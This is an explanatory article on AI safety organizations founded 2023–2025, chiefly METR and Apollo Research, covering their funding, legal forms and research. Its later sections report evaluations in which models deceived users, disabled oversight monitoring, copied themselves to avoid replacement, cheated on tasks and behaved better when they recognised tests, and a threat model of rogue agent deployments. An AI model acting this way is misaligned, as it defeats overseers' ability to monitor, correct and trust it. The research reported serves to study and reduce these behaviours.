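# AI safety research organizations founded from 2023 to 2025 and how they started

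## What a founder needed to know in early 2023

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Until 2022 most of it took place in a few AI companies, university groups and a handful of small nonprofits. Between 2023 and 2025 researchers started new organizations, including METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research, Timaeus, Goodfire, Transluce and LawZero. Some are charities funded by grants and others are companies with investors. Their founders had to choose a research problem, find funding and pick a legal form, which limited who could fund them.

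### The field and its money

The independent part of the field was tiny. Thomas and Eli (2022), who spent about 75 hours working out who was doing what, listed three researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group under Paul Christiano, and 12 to 15 research staff at Redwood Research, which studied how models work internally and how to train them to withstand hostile inputs. The Center for AI Safety, which tried to draw mainstream machine-learning researchers into the subject, had seven to ten people. FAR AI, an incubator for new research agendas, had perhaps nine, and Conjecture, a London company, had about 20. Together, these five organizations had roughly 50 to 60 people, and three of the five had appeared only in 2022. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 30 researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

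Much of the money behind such groups disappeared in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed a grantmaker, the Future Fund, since February. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) estimated that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, though this may be too high because some grantees may never have received the money. Only Open Philanthropy spent more, about $73 million over the whole year. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning in a letter of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

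Some people at groups that already had FTX money also feared that the bankruptcy court would claw it back, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. ARC had a $1.25 million FTX grant and concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to set the money aside, and in 2024 it returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. ARC had spent little of the money and had other supporters, and it acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had neither advantage.

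Open Philanthropy reacted by pausing most new "longtermist" grants, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, the movement from which much of this money came. By early 2023 it had lifted the pause and raised its standard. Staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months and asked which they would make again. About 40% of the money would have qualified outright under the new standard, and another 30% under conditions, for instance that the grant took little time to investigate. Open Philanthropy still expected its total spending in these areas to hold steady or rise, but new applicants faced more competition, including from grantees who had lost their Future Fund money.

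Public attention to AI, meanwhile, was growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy filing and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. It was debatable whether all this justified new organizations. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay from later in 2023, conceded that joining an existing group is normally wiser, because a new one may run out of money or fail to hire, but argued that the circumstances were not normal and that the field needed more places that could employ people full-time.

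A founder looking for a first cheque in 2023 had five main places to try:

- **Open Philanthropy**, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025, spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its median AI safety grant was $265,000 and its average $1.7 million.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund**, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, usually ran two rounds a year. It gave AI safety groups about $7 million in 2022 and $13 million in the first round of 2023 alone.
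- **The Long-Term Future Fund** made small grants, with a median of $23,000, often to individuals. About 40% of its own money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was only partly a second opinion.
- **Manifund** is a website where projects post their funding requests in public, and where donors or "regrantors" with budgets of their own choose among them.
- **Venture investors** buy shares in young companies in the hope of a large return. By 2023 they had put $25 million into Conjecture.

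Many people entered the field through MATS, then called SERI MATS, a training programme in which participants do research under an experienced mentor. Thomas wrote most of the 2022 survey as a participant.

### Evaluations and interpretability

Two kinds of research recur among the new organizations. The first is evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to judge its risks. To measure ability, testers might give a model a command line and a small budget, ask it to rent a server and start a working copy of itself there, and record which steps it completes without help. To measure tendency, they would give the model an ordinary job and watch whether it copies itself without being asked. In 2022 Beth Barnes was building tests of ability at ARC, with a team that later became METR. Thomas and Eli describe the aim as finding out how close a model was to being able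 to seek power successfully, leaving aside whether it would try. Thomas thought the hard part was getting developers to slow down after a bad result, though the tests might teach researchers how models fail even if developers carried on. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that abilities would jump too fast for such tests to help. The work grew anyway. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimated that ARC had 13 full-time staff on evaluations and that about 50 people worked on them elsewhere.

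Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found small components in language models that help predict repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, these components locate the earlier "Mrs", pick up the word after it and make "Dalloway" more likely to come next. Interpretability researchers hope to explain more important behaviour in the same way, so that a developer could detect deception that a model's answers do not reveal. In 2022, Thomas objected that larger models would be harder to interpret and that published findings would help people build stronger systems.

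### Four legal forms

The quickest way to start was under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that legally houses a new project, receives its grants and handles its administration. Northeastern Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common versions. Under Model A, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, which employs the staff, owns the assets and makes the final decisions, usually for 10–15% of donations. Under Model C, the project remains a separate, self-run body and receives its money from the sponsor as grants, for a fee of 4–9%. Under both models, donors and foundations can give as they would to any charity. Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, typically charges 5–10%.

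Leaving a sponsor takes longer, because the founders of a Model A project set up a new charity, wait for the tax authorities to recognize it and then ask the sponsor to hand over the assets. The new charity has no inherent right to them, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* points out. In rare cases a sponsor may reject the successor. It may also hold back some cash for several months in case unknown debts turn up.

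A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity in its own right. Individuals can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can make grants to it with little extra paperwork. In return, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations*, none of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A board runs it, with no shareholders to elect or remove that board. Its assets must permanently serve charitable purposes, even if it closes.

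For that reason a charity cannot simply turn into a company. The law professor Darryll Jones explains in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that a "conversion" is really a sale in which the new company buys the charity's assets at fair market value and the proceeds remain charitable. A California charity with any assets also needs the attorney general's written consent to change form, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Conversions Between a For-Profit Corporation and Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation*.

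An ordinary company raises money from customers and by selling shares. Shareholders elect the board, and under the law of Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors may weigh other interests only as a means to that end. California lets a company become a charity, but only if the holders of every outstanding share agree, so a single investor can block the change. After the conversion, the company's assets are tied to charity as firmly as any other nonprofit's.

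A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. It sells shares and pays tax like any other company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Enforcement is weak because the company must report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its shareholders, and in a private company only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over whether directors balanced these interests. An ordinary company can become a PBC and keep its shareholders and assets, but a nonprofit corporation cannot merge with a PBC.

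Founders in 2023 had to guess how courts would read these duties when control of a PBC changed hands. Delaware's first written decision on the question came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. The court held that directors of a PBC need not pursue only the highest price, and it dismissed the claims because an informed and disinterested committee had approved the deal. The same protection should cover directors who turn down a high offer for the sake of a safety mission, and it also covers those who accept one, provided they have weighed the mission first.

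### A gift and an investment of $500,000

Suppose a donor gives a new team $500,000, about twice Open Philanthropy's median grant, through a fiscal sponsor that charges 10%. The donor gets a tax deduction, the sponsor keeps $50,000 and the team can spend $450,000. If the team leaves the sponsor when $200,000 is still unspent, that money belongs to the sponsor, which passes it to the team's new charity, not to the founders. Astera Institute's *Explore fiscal sponsorship* warns that some sponsors transfer funds only to another 501(c)(3), so a team that has started a company instead may get nothing.

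If the team had been a charity from the start, it would have received the full $500,000. If its researchers had then built a software tool worth $800,000 and wanted to sell it through their own company, that company would have had to pay the charity $800,000 for it, and the charity would have had to spend the money on its mission.

A donor gets no charitable deduction for a gift to a company, including a PBC. A private foundation can still make a grant to a company if it supervises how the money is spent. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand, get a signed promise to repay any money not used for the agreed purpose, collect regular reports from the recipient, and report to the IRS itself. These requirements give small foundations a good reason to prefer charities.

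The $500,000 could instead come from an investor. A charity or a project inside one has no shares to sell, so the most it can offer is to repay a loan. An ordinary company can sell new shares. If the two sides agree that the company is worth $5 million including the new money, the investor gets 10%. If a buyer later pays $50 million for the company, and it has sold no more shares in the meantime, the investor receives $5 million. If the company fails, the investor probably loses the whole $500,000.

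In a PBC the same money buys the same 10%. Suppose one buyer offers $50 million and plans to shut down the safety research, while another offers $40 million and would continue it. Under the reasoning of the 2026 ruling, the board can take the lower offer, and the investor would receive $1 million less. An investor with 10% of the shares could sue over how the board weighed the money against the research, but someone who had donated $500,000 to the same company could not. Foundations can also buy shares, through what tax law calls a program-related investment, but they must then get written commitments much like those for a grant.

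### Which organizations, and which dates

The following sections cover organizations that took up technical safety research and announced themselves or became legally independent between 2023 and 2025. Each main case has a founding document (an announcement, launch letter or first funding application) that states the organization's plans, which readers can compare with what it did later. Most of these groups lasted long enough to leave a record, so they are a poor guide to how often such ventures fail.

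Their founding dates are hard to fix because a team may plan for months before it incorporates, and may announce itself before or after that. Fiscal sponsorship lengthens the process. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, a new charity typically runs no programmes and raises no money until it has tax recognition, and until then the project continues inside its sponsor. The charity and the project should not use exactly the same name while both exist. A group can therefore have staff, publications and a reputation more than a year before the legal entity that now has its name begins to operate. METR's team worked inside ARC before it separated, and Apollo Research changed its legal form years after its announcement. For these reasons, the cases appear roughly in the order the teams began work, with separate dates for incorporation, announcement and legal independence where available.

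## METR: an evaluation team becomes a separate nonprofit

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's theory group, and became a separate charity in December 2023. The team first tested whether a language model could keep itself running without human help. By late 2026, some of its staff had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as an employee.

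### A testing team inside a theory group

Beth Barnes, who founded the team, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined ARC. She told Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP (episode 34, 2024), that the project grew out of conversations with Christiano about what a good AI company should do and only gradually became "a real organization".

ARC was an unlikely home for the team because it was a theory group looking for methods of aligning future AI systems, whereas Barnes needed engineers, contractors and access to companies' models. The two projects shared a purpose, since Barnes's team hoped to define the point at which a company should not train a larger model until it could show that its models were aligned. But convenience probably mattered as much, since Christiano was already involved and ARC was already a charity that had donors and could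 sponsor foreign researchers for work visas without entering the annual lottery. The two groups had little to do with each other day to day. The team, which called itself ARC Evals, described its work on its early home page as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC. The team's two advisers were Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

At first, ARC apparently paid for the team out of its general funds. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and another $1.25 million over two years that November. The second grant was the same size as the FTX grant that ARC set aside after the exchange collapsed, though Open Philanthropy described it only as general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) included another $2,179,000 for ARC from Jaan Tallinn.

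The earliest known funding specifically for the evaluation team dates from the first half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed $3,247,000 for "General Support of Evals Team", with ARC as the receiving charity. This was the largest grant in the round, about a quarter of what the fund gave AI safety groups in that round, and larger than any of the grants to ARC as a whole. By then ARC was acting roughly as a fiscal sponsor for Barnes's team, which could evidently raise money under its own name.

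### Testing whether a model could copy itself

The early home page is the best founding document for METR, because the team described there what it was testing and what it might do next. ARC Evals focused on "autonomous replication", an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If a system with harmful aims could do this and also resist being shut down, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage. A developer whose model could not replicate this way had a simple, testable argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

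Barnes told Filan that she also started there because most of the worst scenarios require a model to make plans, gather resources and act in sequence, so a single family of tests could cover many dangers. She left biological and chemical weapons to people who knew those fields better.

Her team designed tests by working backwards from a threat. A model trying to spread might have to find criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tried to stop them. Researchers cannot let a model do that, so they looked for harmless tasks that needed similar abilities, such as installing an open-source language model on a server. They gave the model a task description and some tools, and asked it for a next action. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. If it could do harm, they simulated the result, for instance by having a researcher answer an email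 meant for a stranger, following the experiment's instructions. When the model got stuck, the researchers changed the prompt slightly to see whether it could succeed with a little help.

Such a test is easy to get wrong. Barnes described a research engineer from Anthropic who scored zero on one of the team's harder tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. The score clearly did not reflect the engineer's ability, and a model can fail for equally uninformative reasons.

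OpenAI approached the team for help testing GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. ARC published an account of both projects on March 17, 2023, according to METR's publication list, *Research*. ARC Evals reported that even the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps towards replicating. It added that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a task to bring out abilities that prompting alone may miss.

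Later experience gave the result some support. The team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and Barnes told Filan that this happened less than they had expected. She still could not rule out that somebody would find a trick that made the model far more capable.

### Responsible scaling policies

The tests were useful only if a bad result changed what a company did. From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk discussed what companies should promise in advance. These discussions led to the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what safeguards it would need if it found them, and under what conditions it would stop building more capable models.

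The team first wanted to prescribe the safeguards itself. Barnes told Filan that it gave this up because the companies differed too much. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so strict security rules would be relatively easy for it to meet, while OpenAI would have had to build much of this from nothing. Rules that allowed for every company's situation became complicated by exceptions, and simple rules had to be much stricter than necessary. The team settled for letting each company set its own red lines and hoped that outside pressure would improve them over time.

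Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy. Barnes thought the emphasis on red lines came mostly from her team, though Anthropic had done some of the thinking independently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to write their own policies. By February 2025, METR's *Updates* listed published policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

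This idea has spread more widely among AI companies than any other of METR's, but in a weaker form than the team first considered. ARC Evals had been exploring setting its own voluntary standards and certifying companies that met them. Under the policies that companies adopted, each company writes its own standard. Barnes praised Anthropic's policy for stating clearly when the company would stop. She read OpenAI's section on security as a promise to have good security, without a commitment to halt if it fell short.

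### Independence from ARC, and a correction

On December 4, 2023, ARC Evals announced that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending and that it was now METR, a standalone nonprofit. Like ARC, METR is a 501(c)(3) charity. In April 2024 Barnes moved to head of research and Emma Abele became executive director. Barnes was chief executive by early 2025, and Chris Painter, who had led the policy work, was president by September 2026.

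In May 2024, METR published a correction to the common belief that it audited AI companies. It said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not provided meaningful oversight of OpenAI or Anthropic. It described the projects as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve.

It gave several reasons. The team had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Barnes said that it could only ask the companies afterwards for permission to publish related research. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to release a model. The team's access had also been too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4, but the team could not fine-tune them and never had the version that the public received. The public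 version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. Tests of the early versions could therefore miss abilities of the released one.

Barnes was puzzled that people had misunderstood, since her team had told *Time* magazine that these were not audits. The team's early home page helps explain the confusion. Near the top, the team wrote that it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems, and in the next sentence it mentioned that it might offer certification. It said only at the end of the page that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation.

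According to the correction, METR's priority was the science of evaluation, which meant working out which tests to run and whether a given test justified its conclusion. A government, a company or another contractor could then run the tests. Barnes compared this with other industries, where the people who work out how to measure safety often don't do the crash tests themselves. METR did not rule out becoming an evaluator if companies or governments gave it enough access and it could hire for the work without neglecting its research.

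### Who pays for METR

METR's first large award came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists brought together by the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* put the total at about $38 million for a joint project called Canary. METR's share was about $17 million, more than five times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 recommendation. It was for developing tests of how well AI systems act on their own and helping companies and governments run them. The rest was for parallel work at RAND, a policy research institute, mainly on how people might misuse AI.

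In late 2025 METR told donors that it could make excellent use of about $15 million in the coming year, or $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, some of which may be for later years.

The supporters METR names on its current website include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, though the list is incomplete. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

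METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept what it calls significant free use of their models for evaluations and its other research and engineering. In a fundraising appeal, METR explained that refusing the funding was expensive because it had to use donations to compete with the companies' salaries. It needs researchers the companies would also like to hire, because it has to judge the increasingly technical arguments that companies make about the safety of their own models.

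### Is METR independent?

The free access is one reason to doubt METR's independence. A company that pays its evaluator nothing can still decide how much the evaluator sees, and may show it less next time if the evaluator offends it. Personal ties are another reason. Karnofsky, who advised the team at ARC, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and he had co-founded the organization that gave ARC some of its first grants. At least one critic concluded from such links that it was inaccurate to call METR independent.

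When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and had more or less forgotten about it. She thought it made little practical difference because confidentiality agreements already covered anything she had learned in private. She also owned OpenAI shares, 80% of which she pledged to charity. She sold all of her shares in 2023, so she probably still had some while her team was testing GPT-4.

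METR conceded part of the criticism in the fundraising appeal, writing that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and giving the free access as an example. At the time, it was willing to take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

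METR also argues that its position is better than the alternatives. Most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Barnes told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that METR could be more credible because it had the technical knowledge without a commercial reason to exaggerate. That is a fair reply to anyone who suspects METR of selling favourable reports, since it has no such income to lose. But resolving the worry about access would take terms that a company cannot easily withdraw, and METR acknowledged in 2024 that it did not yet have such formal arrangements.

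### From replication to time horizons

METR's research meanwhile moved from self-copying to the broader question of how much AI systems can do without help, and in particular whether they can do AI research. In 2024 METR published work on both, including a comparison of AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) with human experts on research tasks. Barnes gave 80,000 Hours two arguments for the change. First, a model that could automate much of AI research might speed up progress so much that people could not keep up, even if it had no other dangerous ability. Second, the first dangerous models will probably lack some of the skills they would need to take over. But a model that is good at AI research could acquire those skills, so a test showing that it lacks them today would offer little reassurance.

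The team also wanted a better scale. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) asked for a score that would rise as models became more dangerous and whose absolute value would show when a company needed new safeguards. Most test scores cannot do this, because a score of 70% on one set of questions has no obvious meaning outside that set.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined METR's time horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and gave the same tasks to AI models.

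Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, 67% of the half-hour tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 33% of the two-hour tasks. Its time horizon is one hour, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The hour is the person's working time, and the model may finish in a few minutes. The model could not simply take over an hour of somebody's work, because it fails at half of the tasks of that length and an employer may need it to succeed nearly always.

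In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Depending on the data and the method, the doubling time could be anything from three months to a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, while one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold.

Progress was at the fast end of the range. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At the old rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by then.

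The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR noted in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that leading models could already complete many of them, so it had to build longer ones. The 27-hour figure applies to new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. METR also found that models were improving at work that is hard to score, but a single number is less meaningful for that kind of work.

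### The developer trial

A model that passes tests may still be of little use in real work. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI. But the programmers believed that AI was making them faster.

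This seemed to contradict the rapid growth in time horizons, so METR looked for an explanation by giving an AI agent a few tasks from the trial. The agent often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Time horizons are measured largely on tasks that a computer can score, so they may overstate how much finished work a model can deliver.

METR described the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. People who know a project well have less to gain from help than newcomers, and the tools have improved a lot since. By November 2025 METR was running a larger version with about 40 programmers, and it later changed the experiment's design. The 19% figure therefore doesn't show how AI affects programmers in late 2026. The finding most likely to last is that people can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, which is a good reason to measure the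 effect.

### Judging whole companies

Most of METR's early work with companies was on models that were about to be released. Barnes came to think that this was often the wrong time to test. She told 80,000 Hours that a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, long before any customer sees it. A company that has spent heavily on training a model will also find it hard not to use it. She suggested that pre-release tests could do harm if they delayed the release, because outsiders would then have less chance to discover what the company had built.

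A second problem was that a capable model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it ran an automated review of the model's written reasoning. The review suggested that the model was probably not holding back, though it found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI fill out a checklist about facts that could have made the results misleading. The answers reassured METR, but it was relying on OpenAI's word that they were true.

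These two concerns led to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. The report covered the risk from each company's overall use of AI and was not tied to any one model's release.

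METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

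The evidence on motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an extreme step to gain lasting power. On ability, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

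This was close to the question Barnes's team had started with, but the answer had become much less reassuring. A small edit to METR's website reflects the same change. The early home page listed finding new security holes in software among the things AI would probably do at some point. METR has since removed that item, with a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do it.

### Six people inside Anthropic

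METR's work with companies became more intrusive during 2026. Its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new weaknesses in both. They also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated how agents had behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's own security now matters more because it holds companies' secrets. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

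In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. OpenAI followed in November with an agreement for embedded evaluation by several assessors, including METR.

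The terms at Anthropic address much of what METR complained about in 2024. METR's staff can see far more than a few early versions of a model, and they can publish conclusions that the company dislikes. The comparison with bank examiners is limited, however, because examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank. METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic still decides which models to build and release.

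## Apollo Research: a deception-testing group becomes a company

Apollo Research is a London organization that studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. It began in May 2023 as a project inside a charity. Its founders warned at the time that making money from safety work could distort it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, with venture investors and a product to sell.

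### Detecting deception first

Apollo Research announced itself on May 30, 2023, with eight founding members, about as many people as the Center for AI Safety had in 2022. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, had grown up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety. That autumn Hobbhahn, then 27, told Prospect that the name referred mainly to the Greek god, for his association with truth and light. Lee Sharkey, who led research and strategy, had worked on interpretability at Conjecture, according to his MATS profile. Chris Akin ran operations. The other researchers and engineers were Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge, who soon left on good terms. Apollo thought it could start with such a large team because many of its members had already worked together.

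Their main concern was a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Apollo called this deception in 2023 and now usually calls it scheming. It considered deception a crucial step in many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

Apollo wanted to detect deception before trying to fix it, because a fix is hard to develop without a way to detect the problem. If a model trained to be honest gives honest answers, the training may have worked, or it may have taught the model to behave well only when somebody is checking. A developer who can tell the difference can try a method, see it fail and try another. Apollo described this as turning a problem that people have one chance to solve into one they can attempt many times. Good detection would also give lawmakers concrete examples and give companies evidence about a model before releasing it. But detection alone would not make AI safe,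 since somebody would still have to find a fix.

The weakness of this plan is that a model able to deceive its developers may also deceive its testers. Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to get past every behavioural test, so it set up two research arms, one to test behaviour and one to look inside the models, and hoped to combine them later.

The behavioural arm would break strategic deception into the parts a model needs for it, which are goals, the ability to plan towards them and some knowledge of its own situation. Researchers would look for these while giving the model a lot of help, then reduce the help and see whether it still deceived anyone. They would then study which training methods made models more deceptive. Testing the parts separately was safer than testing them together. Apollo compared it to finding that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one.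 Critics feared that such research could create a dangerous model or give others a blueprint. Apollo found this plausible but judged that the models of 2023 were too weak for the danger to outweigh what researchers would learn, and it promised to keep reviewing that judgement.

The interpretability arm worked on "superposition", the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and is hard to interpret. Early experiments looked promising, but Apollo did not know whether its techniques would work on large models. It planned to scale them up quickly to decide whether to commit to them or drop them.

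Apollo described its approach as "narrow and deep" and that of ARC Evals (later METR) as "broad and less deep". Apollo planned to focus on deception and do basic interpretability research from the start. It added that a second team would be useful even without these differences, since two separate teams are less likely to share blind spots.

### Early funding and a late departure

Unnamed donors gave Apollo enough money to start, but it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Apollo Research (2023) estimated on its website that it could use another $4–6 million. On June 4, after revising its hiring plans, it raised the estimate to $7–10 million.

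Open Philanthropy filled the first gap that same month by recommending a grant of $1,535,480, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). The grant was nearly six times its median AI safety grant. It also gave Apollo $2,178,700 for general support. The two grants total about $3.7 million, roughly half the lower end of what Apollo had said it could use. In December 2024 Apollo was still telling donors that it could use more funding, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024).

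The fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity whose 501(c)(3) status also covered gifts to Apollo. Apollo planned to leave after 6 to 12 months, by May 2024, but did not announce its departure until January 2026, about 20 months late. It then gave detailed reasons for its new legal form but did not explain the delay. The sponsorship does not seem to have held back Apollo's research, since Apollo did most of its best-known work during those extra months.

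### Tests of deception, and models that recognize them

Apollo's first prominent result was a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GPT-4 acted as a trader at a simulated firm that was under pressure to improve its results. It received an insider tip, traded on it although it had been told that management disapproved, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) reported that the BBC and Bloomberg covered the demonstration. Apollo had planned such demonstrations in 2023, hoping that controlled examples would shift the burden of proof onto AI companies. The example showed that a model could deceive its user without being instructed to, but not how often this happens in practice.

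In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. That December it published *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a study of six leading models. Researchers gave each model a goal and some tools, and let it discover while it worked that its developers wanted something else. The model could then scheme, for instance by switching off a monitoring system or copying what appeared to be its own files to another server. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test. The conflict was "in-context" because the goal came from the model's instructions, so the study did not show that training had given the models hidden goals of their own.

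o1 rarely took the most dramatic actions. Futurism reported that it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of the cases where it had evidence that acting on its goal would lead to a shutdown. It tried to copy itself elsewhere in 2% of the cases where it came across its developers' plans to replace it.

Some critics thought the models were only playing the part of evil AIs from stories in their training data. Apollo replied that a model playing that part could still do real harm if a company deployed it. That is a good answer to anyone who considers the behaviour harmless, but the tests do not show how common scheming would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had set up the conflict and in most tests had told the model to pursue its goal above everything else.

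In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, which might appear before full scheming does. They wrote 26 tests for these actions, then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of written rules against them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the training as an early method.

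The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought so. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the training making models more alert to tests. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of autumn 2026 by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes Balesni as one of the first people to notice that models recognize tests. By then Balesni had left Apollo for OpenAI, which had just fired all three of them.

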